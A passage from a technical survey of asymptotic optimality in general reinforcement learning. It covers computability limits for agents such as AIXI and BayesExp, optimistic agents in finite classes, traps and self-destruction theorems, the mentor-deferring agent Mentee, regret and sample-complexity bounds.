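Suppose staying on the island gives a reward of 1/2 per step, jumping in gives 0, and after that swimming gives 1 per step forever and sinking gives 0 forever. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it would swim, it values the jump at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Staying is worth 0.5, so it never jumps and never learns that it would have swum. Jumping and then swimming would be worth 0.9, so the agent's shortfall is 0.4. After a jump, the shortfall of its predicted behaviour would be 0.5, which is 25% larger, so the assumption fails.

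Wyeth tried to replace the assumption with a requirement that the agent trust its own future behaviour enough from the start, but a later note in the post marks the theorem as broken.

Kim and Lee remove the assumption by making Self-AIXI choose a random action with a fixed probability at each step. Sooner or later the agent jumps by chance. Once it is in the water, swimming has the higher predicted value, so it almost certainly swims. With few changes, the proof for AIQI also shows that this version of Self-AIXI is asymptotically ε-optimal, with an ε that depends on the exploration rate.

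The guarantee covers every environment in the agent's class, but it still assumes that the agent's class of policies contains the policy it actually follows, including its random actions. Catt and colleagues gave no example of such a class of policies. Wyeth notes that reflective oracles provide one, and with them the guarantee extends to all computable environments.

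## Computable agents and smaller classes of environment

Every agent described so far that succeeds in all computable environments is uncomputable. In the second part of their negative theorem, Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in all computable environments.

### An environment that predicts the agent

For any computable deterministic policy π, let μ be the environment that gives a reward of 1 if the agent's action differs from the one π would take after the same history, and 0 otherwise. μ is computable because a program for it needs only a copy of π's program and a line that compares two actions.

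An agent that follows π gets reward 0 at every step in μ, while an agent that runs π's program and then takes a different action gets reward 1 at every step. The optimal value is therefore 1, and π's value is always 1 below it, whatever the discount function. The policy fails all three criteria, and it is not asymptotically ε-optimal for any ε below 1.

The agent cannot learn from its failures because it only ever observes a reward of 0, just as it would in an environment where no action is ever rewarded.

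Lattimore and Hutter say the proof contains no really new ideas and trace its method to Shane Legg's 2006 work on prediction. The method fails against an uncomputable policy, because μ has to run the policy and would then be uncomputable too.

### Randomising does not help

A randomised agent is harder to predict because its random choices cannot be computed in advance. But if a program can calculate the agent's action probabilities to any desired accuracy, an environment can still reward the actions the agent is unlikely to take.

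Suppose an agent has two actions, up and down. At each step, the environment computes an estimate of the probability that the agent will choose up, with an error of at most 0.01. If the estimate is 1/2 or less, up earns a reward of 1 and down earns 0. Otherwise the rewards are swapped. The agent therefore chooses the rewarded action with probability at most 0.51.

The environment has to use an estimate because no program can decide for every computable number whether it is at most 1/2. If the number is exactly 1/2, closer approximations never rule out that it is slightly larger.

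The agent's expected reward is at most 0.51 at every future step, so its value is at most 0.51 after every history. An informed agent would always choose the rewarded action and so have a value of 1. The gap between these values is at least 0.49 at every step of every run. Since the gap, its expectation and its running average do not tend to zero, the agent fails all three criteria. With ten actions, the environment can reward the least likely one, which makes the gap about 0.9.

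Cohen and colleagues state that a simple modification of the 2011 proof rules out strong optimality for computable randomised policies, but they do not spell it out. The argument above does, and it also covers the other two criteria. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a computable policy with access to random numbers could be weakly optimal for some discount function, though they thought it unlikely. If the agent's program always finishes, another program can calculate the agent's action probabilities by going through the random numbers the agent might have drawn and keeping those that fit its actions so far. The argument above therefore applies to these policies too, and none of them is weakly optimal for any discount function.

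They asked the same question about an agent that reads its random numbers from a table drawn in advance. Under geometric discounting, the answer is again no for almost every table. By the law of large numbers, the agent's average reward in the environment above is at most 0.51 in the limit, and so is the average of its values. A table drawn at random almost surely provides nothing that helps here, although someone could write uncomputable information into a table by hand.

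### Agents that a program can approximate

Some uncomputable rules are closer to computable than others. A rule is limit computable if a program can produce an endless series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. For example, no program can always determine whether another program will finish. But a program can start with the guess "no", run the other program, and change its guess to "yes" if that program finishes. The guess changes at most once and ends up right, although we may never know whether the current guess is final.

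Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever it is stopped. They argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, since an ordinary computer cannot even approximate anything that is not.

They place AIXI and BayesExp one level higher. These agents would be limit computable for a machine that could also look up whether any given program finishes. The difficulty arises when two actions have exactly the same value. The approximations of the two values may then keep overtaking each other, so the guess about which action to take may never settle. An agent that accepts a slightly suboptimal action avoids this. Its program can keep its current guess until another action looks better by more than a fixed tolerance. Since the approximations converge, it eventually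 stops switching.

Leike and Hutter use this idea to construct a limit-computable version of BayesExp that is weakly optimal in all computable environments, stochastic ones included. They first published it in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015). The agent differs from BayesExp in two ways:

- When it seeks reward at step t, it follows a policy whose value under the mixture is within 2^(−t) of the best. This shortfall vanishes as t grows.
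- When it explores, it follows a plan whose expected information gain is within ε_t/2 of the largest possible. BayesExp explores only if the largest gain exceeds ε_t, so the chosen plan still gains more than ε_t/2. The limited supply of information then allows at most twice as many exploration phases as before.

The theorem limits the growth of the horizon in the same way as for BayesExp, and it also requires the threshold ε_t to be computable.

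This agent is about as close to computable as a weakly optimal agent can be, but nobody could run it and keep its guarantee. A real machine has to stop calculating at some point and act on its latest guess. If it uses any computable rule to decide when to stop, the resulting agent is computable, and some computable environment keeps its gap at 1 forever.

### How much the adversarial environment matters

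Lattimore and Hutter suggest several possible ways around their own theorem. One is that true random noise might help computable agents, but the argument above rules this out. Another is to look for a weaker criterion. Allowing a small fixed shortfall does not weaken the criterion enough, because with two actions no computable agent gets asymptotically closer than about 1/2 to the optimum in every environment.

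Their most substantial reply is that only a single environment defeats the agent, that this environment is roughly as complex as the agent, and that the world does not generally seem to be adversarial in this way. If the agent's shortest program is 10,000 bits long, AIXI's prior gives that environment a weight of about 2^(−10,000).

This is a good reason not to worry about complicated agents, but a weaker reason not to worry about simple ones. A version of AIXI with a fixed limit on its calculations may need only a few pages of code, in which case its adversary also needs only a few pages. Lattimore and Hutter also note an exception when the environment is itself a learning agent. Each side may then benefit from predicting the other, which could lead to an unbounded arms race in complexity.

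A designer who considers such adversaries unrealistic can leave them out of the class. The agent that explores in bursts then becomes computable, apart from its random numbers, as long as a program can list the environments in the class. No program can do this for all computable environments. A program can list all programs, but some run forever on certain histories without producing a response, and no general method can identify which ones do. An agent that tests such a program against its history may wait forever.

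Lattimore and Hutter give the deterministic Markov decision processes with finitely many states and rational rewards as an example of a class that a program can list. Each process is a finite table of whole numbers and fractions. Five states and two actions allow 5^10, or about 9.8 million, transition tables, and the class includes processes with any finite number of states.

A much larger class consists of all deterministic environments that need at most 2^t steps to compute their response at time t. A program can list them by going through all programs and limiting each to 2^t steps at time t. If a program exceeds the limit, the environment gives a fixed default response. The burst agent is weakly optimal in this class under geometric discounting. Its adversary is still computable but cannot belong to the class, so it must sometimes need more than 2^t steps.

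Leike and Hutter show that even in a known computable environment, the exactly optimal action is in general only limit computable, again because of ties. But a program can find an action within 1/t of the best at step t, and the burst agent becomes computable if it takes such an action instead. Under geometric discounting, the agent then loses at most 1/(t·(1 − γ)) in unnormalised value, which tends to zero.

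Smaller classes of environments help the other agents too. Cohen and colleagues note that Inq would be computable for any finite class, and perhaps for any class whose membership a program can decide.

### Finite classes and optimistic agents

In a finite class, a computable agent need not even randomise to be strongly optimal. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, prove this for deterministic environments with an agent that assumes the best:

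1. Among the environments that fit the history, it picks the one that promises the highest value.
2. It follows the optimal policy for that environment until an observation contradicts it, and then picks again.

Each contradiction removes at least one environment, so only finitely many contradictions can occur. After the last one, the agent's chosen environment correctly predicts everything the agent observes, so the agent gets the value that environment predicted. The true environment was also a candidate, so this value is at least as high as the true optimal value. The agent's gap is therefore exactly zero from some step on. The chosen environment may still be wrong, since the agent never learns what happens after actions with lower predicted values.

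In the earlier left-or-right choice, where a Bayesian agent may never try right, this agent goes right first. If it gets 0, it goes left forever.

The argument also limits the number of mistakes. With γ = 0.9, 90% of the remaining discount weight lies within the next 22 steps. If nothing contradicts the agent's chosen environment during those steps, the agent gets all the rewards that environment predicts for them and falls short by at most 0.1. Its gap can therefore exceed 0.1 only during the 22 steps before a contradiction. With ten environments there are at most nine contradictions, and so at most 198 such steps. The bound for BayesExp in a class of ten stochastic environments was about 185 million.

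Exploration can be inefficient even when it has a finite bound. In the earlier example, a button either never works or starts to work by step 500, so a single press at step 500 is enough to find out whether it ever works. But if the button never works, the optimistic agent presses it at each of the first 500 steps, because at each step it has not yet ruled out the environment in which the button starts to work at that step.

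On the other hand, optimism avoids some pointless experiments. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, consider one option worth between 0 and 0.3 and another worth between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that wants to reduce its uncertainty might investigate the first, although even its best case is worse than the worst case of the second. The optimistic agent ignores the first option, but it would prefer an option worth between 0.2 and 0.85 to either, because it compares only the best cases.

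The bound grows in proportion to the number of environments, which can be enormous. Sunehag and Hutter reduce it by building environments out of laws, where a law predicts some part of the next observation or reward in some situations. Suppose there are 20 buttons, and each always gives a reward of 1 or always gives a reward of 0. There are 2^20 environments, about a million, but only 40 laws, two for each button. A press that contradicts a law rules out every environment containing that law. At most 20 contradictions are possible, so the bound on steps with a gap above 0.1 falls from about 23 million to 440.

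In a stochastic environment, an observation may make a hypothesis unlikely without refuting it. The optimistic agent therefore drops an environment once it gives the history less than z times the highest probability that any environment gives. The risk of dropping the true environment is small, because the chance that a given wrong environment ever gives the history 1/z times the true probability is at most z. With ten environments and z = 0.001, the gap tends to zero with a probability of at least 99.1%, which falls slightly short of strong optimality.

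### From finite to infinite classes

Some infinite classes have, for any tolerance, a finite subset that contains a close match for every member. Such a class is compact if it also contains its limits. An example is the class of Markov decision processes with a fixed number of states and unknown transition probabilities. Sunehag and Hutter propose running the optimistic agent on such a subset to get within a chosen ε of the optimum.

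This depends on how one measures closeness. Their 2012 paper uses the largest difference in the probability of any event in the infinite future. By that measure, two coins with slightly different odds are as far apart as possible, because the long-run share of heads distinguishes them with certainty. So even for a single coin with unknown odds, no finite set of candidates includes a close match for every possible value of the odds. The 2015 paper instead compares the values of policies, which barely differ between two such coins, and by that measure its example class is compact.

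When a class can only be listed, the agent in the 2015 paper starts with a few environments and adds others one by one. Deterministic environments are again the easiest case. If the agent has added at most N(t) of them by step t, it has seen at most N(t) contradictions. It also makes mistakes before it adds the true environment, but only for a finite time. With N(t) = √t, contradictions account for at most 1,000 mistakes in the first million steps. Since √t/t tends to zero, the agent is weakly optimal.

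Sunehag and Hutter state this theorem for an agent that maximizes only its next reward. For γ above zero, they add that each new environment can also cause mistakes during the horizon before it enters, which multiplies the number of mistakes by a constant. If a program can list the class, a program can also run such an agent without random numbers.

### Classes in which mistakes can be undone

A class can also be easier because its environments let an agent recover from mistakes. In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) study this case with a different standard, the average reward over the agent's whole life. This standard compares the agent with one that acted optimally from the first step, so falling into a trap counts as a failure.

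An environment is recoverable if, after any finite history, some policy can still reach the best possible long-run average reward. For any countable class of recoverable environments, one can construct an agent whose average reward repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to this best value, though it may drop in between. For example, suppose one wrong action at step k stops all reward until step 2k. This environment is recoverable because a finite loss disappears in the long-run average. But each time the agent tries the wrong action, however late, its average reward halves by step 2k.

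For the average reward to converge, an agent has to recover quickly from its mistakes. Suppose one agent acts badly for k steps and then learns what the environment is, while another has acted optimally all along. In what Ryabko and Hutter call a value-stable environment, the first agent can match the second's reward from then on, except for a loss that grows more slowly than k, such as √k but not k/10. They prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, a single policy reaches the best long-run average reward in all of them. Markov decision processes are value-stable if every state always remains reachable.

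For deterministic environments, their agent works somewhat like the optimistic one. It follows its current hypothesis until its average reward is close to what that hypothesis predicts, then tries another that predicts more. Each trial either shows that one of the two hypotheses is false or ends with the agent returning to the first. Because recovery is fast, the agent can keep the reward it loses in these trials negligible.

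No computable agent reaches the best average reward in all computable value-stable environments, although Ryabko and Hutter's theorem provides an uncomputable agent that does. The environment that rewards whatever a given computable policy would not do is value-stable, because an informed agent can start collecting 1 at every step after any history. If the policy is deterministic, it gets an average of 0 there, and if it is randomised with two actions, it gets at most about 1/2.

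A computable agent can succeed if a program can also list the environments in the class. One such class consists of the deterministic Markov decision processes with finitely many states, a fixed finite set of rational rewards, and a route from every state to every other. A program can check whether the routes exist and find the best long-run average reward, which the agent gets by repeating the loop of states with the highest average reward. Ryabko and Hutter's method then gives a computable agent whose average reward converges to the best possible in every environment of the class.

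## What the criteria leave out: traps, destruction and speed

Falling into a trap is a failure by Ryabko and Hutter's standard, but not by the three criteria for asymptotic optimality, because the gap compares the agent with the best policy from its current situation. Suppose we change Inq, the strongly optimal agent, so that it always takes action a first. In some environments, that action leads to a state where the agent can never earn any reward. Its gap is then zero from step 2 on, as in the earlier example of a fatal first choice. In all other computable environments, the agent acts as Inq would from then on. The changed agent is therefore still strongly optimal.

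An agent can waste any finite stretch of time in this way, and Leike and colleagues conclude that an optimal agent can be "arbitrarily lazy". They also point to a tension between the criteria and discounting. With γ = 0.9, an agent at step 1 places 99.997% of its discount weight on the first 100 steps, which don't count toward the criteria.

Asymptotic optimality not only fails to account for traps but also requires an agent to explore them, in case they contain large rewards. Leike and colleagues therefore stated informally in 2017 that, in general, an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

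### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues proved two theorems based on this idea. An event is a set of infinite histories, such as all those in which the agent gets destroyed. It is "accessible infinitely often" if an opportunity to cause it keeps recurring. A program must be able to recognise the opportunity from the history, and following some computable plan from there for k steps must cause the event with a probability above some fixed ε > 0. An event that is not accessible infinitely often "becomes inaccessible".

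Both theorems rely on the earlier No Heaven assumption. For any event, with probability 1:

- If the agent is strongly optimal, the event happens or becomes inaccessible.
- If the agent is weakly optimal, the event happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that no such opportunity takes up a positive share of all steps.

The theorems follow from the "Try Everything" lemmas. Suppose pressing a button destroys the agent with probability 1%. As long as the button remains available, a strongly optimal agent keeps returning to it. Its chance of surviving n presses is 0.99^n, which is 37% for 100 presses and 0.004% for 1,000.

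The published proof treats plans of several steps like single actions, which is not quite right. An agent might start a plan many times, turn back whenever it sees a warning, and finish only when the plan has become harmless. The strong theorem still holds for any event that a program can recognise once it has happened. If the agent keeps meeting the warning, the warning is a recurring context too, so the agent must also carry on from there infinitely often. The weak theorem has a further problem. The weak lemma is secure only for single actions, so a weakly optimal agent might avoid a danger that takes eight presses in a row.

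Neither theorem specifies when the event happens. An agent that presses the dangerous button with probability 1/(100t) at step t will eventually press it with probability 1, but it has an 87% chance of surviving the first million steps, and that chance falls to one half only near step 10^30.

The theorems also apply to good events. A great discovery, for example, either happens or becomes inaccessible, possibly because the agent destroys itself first.

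Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that observations and rewards no longer depend on the agent's actions. But an agent that has copied itself to another machine may not count as destroyed when the original stops receiving rewards. The theorem requires only that some set of histories matches the reader's idea of destruction.

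They call an agent "incapacitated" if its destruction becomes inaccessible. They reason that an advanced agent in the real world must have lost a great deal of ability if it cannot even destroy itself. They note that psychiatric hospitals know a person can do this with just a pen. They accept that the word does not suit a chess program, which can't destroy itself either.

The formal condition also covers much milder cases. An agent that permanently fences off the only cliff loses access to destruction, but perhaps to nothing else. Access can also end because the danger shrinks. If the nth press of a button destroys the agent with probability 1/(n+1)², the agent has a 50% chance of surviving infinitely many presses. Destruction counts as inaccessible here, although every press still carries some risk.

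### Is the standard worth meeting?

Cohen and colleagues conclude that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal in dangerous environments. Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that have them. Asymptotic optimality demands much less than low regret, so it is more surprising that it also leads to ruin. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, had similar doubts about weak optimality, objecting that BayesExp must take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

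In the forum discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader objected to the theorems on the grounds that a real agent knows too much to need such exhaustive exploration. We know, for example, that the laws of physics will not change tomorrow. Cohen replied that we are only pretty sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force an agent to choose between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction. A narrower class of environments would meet the objection, but the designer would have to know which environments to leave out.

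The obvious alternative is a Bayesian agent that stops exploring when the risk is no longer worthwhile. Its behaviour depends on its prior, however, and Leike and Hutter show how little remains of the usual optimality claims for such agents:

- A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the class of all computable environments, every policy meets this standard. If a rival acts differently after some history, there is an environment that produces that history and then gives reward 1 forever for the first policy's action and 0 forever for any other.
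- Another standard is to achieve the highest expected reward under the prior, known as Legg–Hutter intelligence. For any computable policy, some prior puts that policy within ε of the highest score. A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, when tossing a coin would get half of them right.
- Self-optimising policies do not exist for this class.

Leike and Hutter therefore called weak asymptotic optimality the only possible nontrivial standard. They listed strong optimality as impossible because they considered only deterministic policies. For randomised policies, strong optimality and optimality in mean are also nontrivial and independent of any prior.

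This independence and the failure to account for traps have the same cause. The criteria ignore every finite loss, so they never require a designer to weigh one environment against another. A standard that counted ruin would require this. In Hutter's example, two environments reward opposite first actions, and a designer can prefer one action only by judging which environment is likelier or matters more. A commenter in the forum discussion looked for a weaker guarantee and kept returning to maximising expected utility.

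Cohen also argued there that a Bayes-optimal agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but that nothing guarantees it finds the right balance, since almost any policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior.

### Mentee: leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen thinks an agent should leave all exploration to a trusted person. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that works this way. At each step, Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward under a mixture of all computable environments or lets a mentor choose the action. It also keeps a Bayesian mixture over the policies the mentor might be following, and updates it whenever the mentor acts.

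Mentee decides when to defer to its mentor much as Inq decides when to explore. The more it expects to learn from following the mentor for a while, the more likely it is to defer. Unlike Inq, it also counts what it would learn about the mentor's policy.

Two theorems hold if the horizon is bounded, the priors have finite entropy and the mentor's true policy is among Mentee's hypotheses. With probability 1, the chance of deferring tends to zero, and Mentee's value is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, up to an arbitrarily small shortfall. As in the proof for Inq, the predictions become accurate, here both for the mentor's policy and for Mentee's own. It chooses the policy with the highest predicted value, so, with μ the true environment and ξ the mixture,

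V_μ(Mentee) ≈ V_ξ(Mentee) ≥ V_ξ(mentor) ≈ V_μ(mentor)

An agent that always deferred would also match the mentor, but it would take up all of the mentor's time and could never do better.

Mentee can avoid the destruction described by the theorems because it need not try what its mentor never tries. But Cohen and colleagues warn that it may still generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward. The guarantee does not rule this out, since it too compares values from Mentee's current history. The mentor's actions must also be safe when control is shared, because Mentee decides at every step whether to defer and could take over while the mentor is partway across a road.

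Another approach is to let a person block dangerous actions, which Cohen and colleagues consider better if the person can recognise every danger in time. Mentee requires only that the mentor does not take dangerous actions, and the mentor may avoid them simply because they are complicated and unfamiliar. Cohen and colleagues know of no guarantee for general environments that is stronger than matching a mentor and does not lead to destruction or incapacitation.

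The Mentee experiment used a 10 × 10 grid-world like the one used for Inq, with the same short planning, but added traps. Dispensers stood at least five moves from the start, and each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. The results are averages over 20 runs.

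Mentee earned more than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. An agent that crosses four unexplored cells has only a 41% chance of avoiding every trap. Mentee was still inefficient, because its deferral rate fell slowly and it took time to return to a dispenser after the mentor led it away.

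The comparison favours Mentee, whose mentor had information that the other agents lacked. It also leaves out a plain Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward without extra exploration. The results therefore don't show how much of Mentee's gain came from the mentor's help and how much from not exploring by itself. Catt lists another open question: how close Mentee is to being computable.

### What optimality buys when mistakes can be undone

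Asymptotic optimality is more useful in environments where mistakes do no lasting damage, because there it can limit regret. Regret is the highest expected total reward that any policy could collect in the first m steps, minus the agent's own expected total reward over those steps. It is undiscounted and includes the full loss from early mistakes. If an agent falls into a trap at step 1, its regret may grow in proportion to m.

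Leike and colleagues exclude such cases with a recoverability condition. An environment is recoverable if, as t grows, the following difference tends to zero for even the worst policy π:

|E[V_t^opt after following the optimal policy] − E[V_t^opt after following π]|

An environment is recoverable if an agent, no matter how badly it has acted before a late step t, can then switch to the optimal policy and expect almost the same value as if it had acted optimally all along. If the environment is recoverable and the discount function meets three conditions, any agent that is optimal in mean, such as Thompson sampling, provably has sublinear regret, so its average loss per step tends to zero.

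The proof compares the agent with an arbitrary rival. At a late step, the agent's expected value is close to the optimal value from its own history. By recoverability, this is close to the optimal value from the rival's history, which is at least as high as the rival's own value. No rival can therefore expect noticeably more discounted reward from any late step onward. The conditions on the discount function let them turn this into a statement about undiscounted totals:

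- *Every step has positive weight.* Otherwise the agent could throw away all the reward at steps that carry no weight.
- *The weights never increase.* Suppose each even step had only 1% of the weight of the step after it. An optimal agent would then give up a reward of 1 at an even step to gain 0.02 at the next, and lose 0.98 every two steps.
- *The horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.* Otherwise, Leike and colleagues argue, the agent might keep spending a fixed share of its life on exploration.

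The third concern is justified for individual runs. In the earlier example of Thompson sampling with long trials, each trial raises the average loss per step back above 0.2. But regret is an expected value, and optimality in mean already makes such trials increasingly unlikely. The proof extends to horizons proportional to age if the rival acts optimally after step m, which does not change the regret. The third condition therefore seems stronger than necessary.

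Geometric discounting meets all three conditions but makes recoverability hard to satisfy. Suppose every step gives a reward of 1, except that a wrong action stops all reward for the next ten steps. With γ = 0.9, an agent that has just made this mistake can get a value of only 0.35 instead of 1, no matter how late the mistake happens. The environment is therefore not recoverable, even though the agent loses only about ten units of reward per mistake. With γ_t = e^(−√t)/√t, the same mistake lowers the value by about 0.05 at step 10,000 and 0.005 at step 1,000,000, so the environment is recoverable.

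Without recoverability, even the optimal discounted policy can have linear regret. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can get either a reward of 1 per step for 22 steps and nothing afterwards, or 1/2 per step forever. The first option has a normalized discounted value of 0.90 and the second 0.50, so the optimal policy takes the first. After 1,000 steps it has collected 22 units of reward instead of 500, even though the gap between its discounted value and the optimal value has been zero throughout.

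### Why there is no rate

None of the guarantees over all computable environments limits how long an agent takes to learn. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) proves such a limit for finite classes of environments. For a class of N environments, its agent MERL has a bound on the number of steps at which the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value exceeds ε. The bound grows roughly like N·(log N)² and holds with any chosen probability below 1.

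MERL works much like the version of BayesExp for finite classes, but it chooses its experiments by value. It follows a policy to which two plausible environments assign very different values, then compares the actual return with both predictions. The method extends to compact infinite classes, where N becomes the number of groups needed to cover the class when each group contains environments with similar values. The class of all computable environments is not compact, and no agent has a single finite bound for it.

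For example, for each string of n bits, let an environment give a reward of 1 at step t if the agent's action matches the t-th bit, and 0 otherwise. After step n, every action gives 1. All 2^n of these environments are computable, and an agent that knows the string always gets 1. Averaged over all the strings, an agent that doesn't know the string gets 1/2 at each of the first n steps. With γ = 0.9, its average gap is at least 0.45 until about 22 steps before step n. In at least one of these environments, it should therefore expect a gap above 0.1 on more than a third of those steps, and n can be arbitrarily large.

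In Bayesian prediction, the total expected error is at most ln(1/w(μ)), a bound that depends on the environment μ. When an agent must also act, it generally cannot achieve even a rate with a different constant for each environment.

Suppose waiting gives a reward of 1/2, and pressing a button at certain rare steps unlocks a reward of 1 forever. Suppose also that these opportunities begin only once the agent's chance of pressing at each step stays at or below 1/2. The agent has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of missing the first n − 1 opportunities, so with γ = 0.9 its expected gap at the nth opportunity is at least about 1/2^(n+1). If the nth opportunity comes no earlier than step 2^(2^n), the times between opportunities grow much faster than this gap shrinks. Making the opportunities rarer still can make the expected gap shrink more slowly than any given computable rate, whatever constant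 multiplies that rate.

A bound on the number of mistakes would not solve the problem of traps either. Lattimore and colleagues point out that in some classes, an agent minimises the number of steps with a large gap by jumping straight into a trap, because it then receives low reward forever whatever it does and is never suboptimal again. MERL does not do this, so it looks inefficient in such classes. They blame the criterion, since jumping into a trap is "clearly sub-optimal by any realistic measure".
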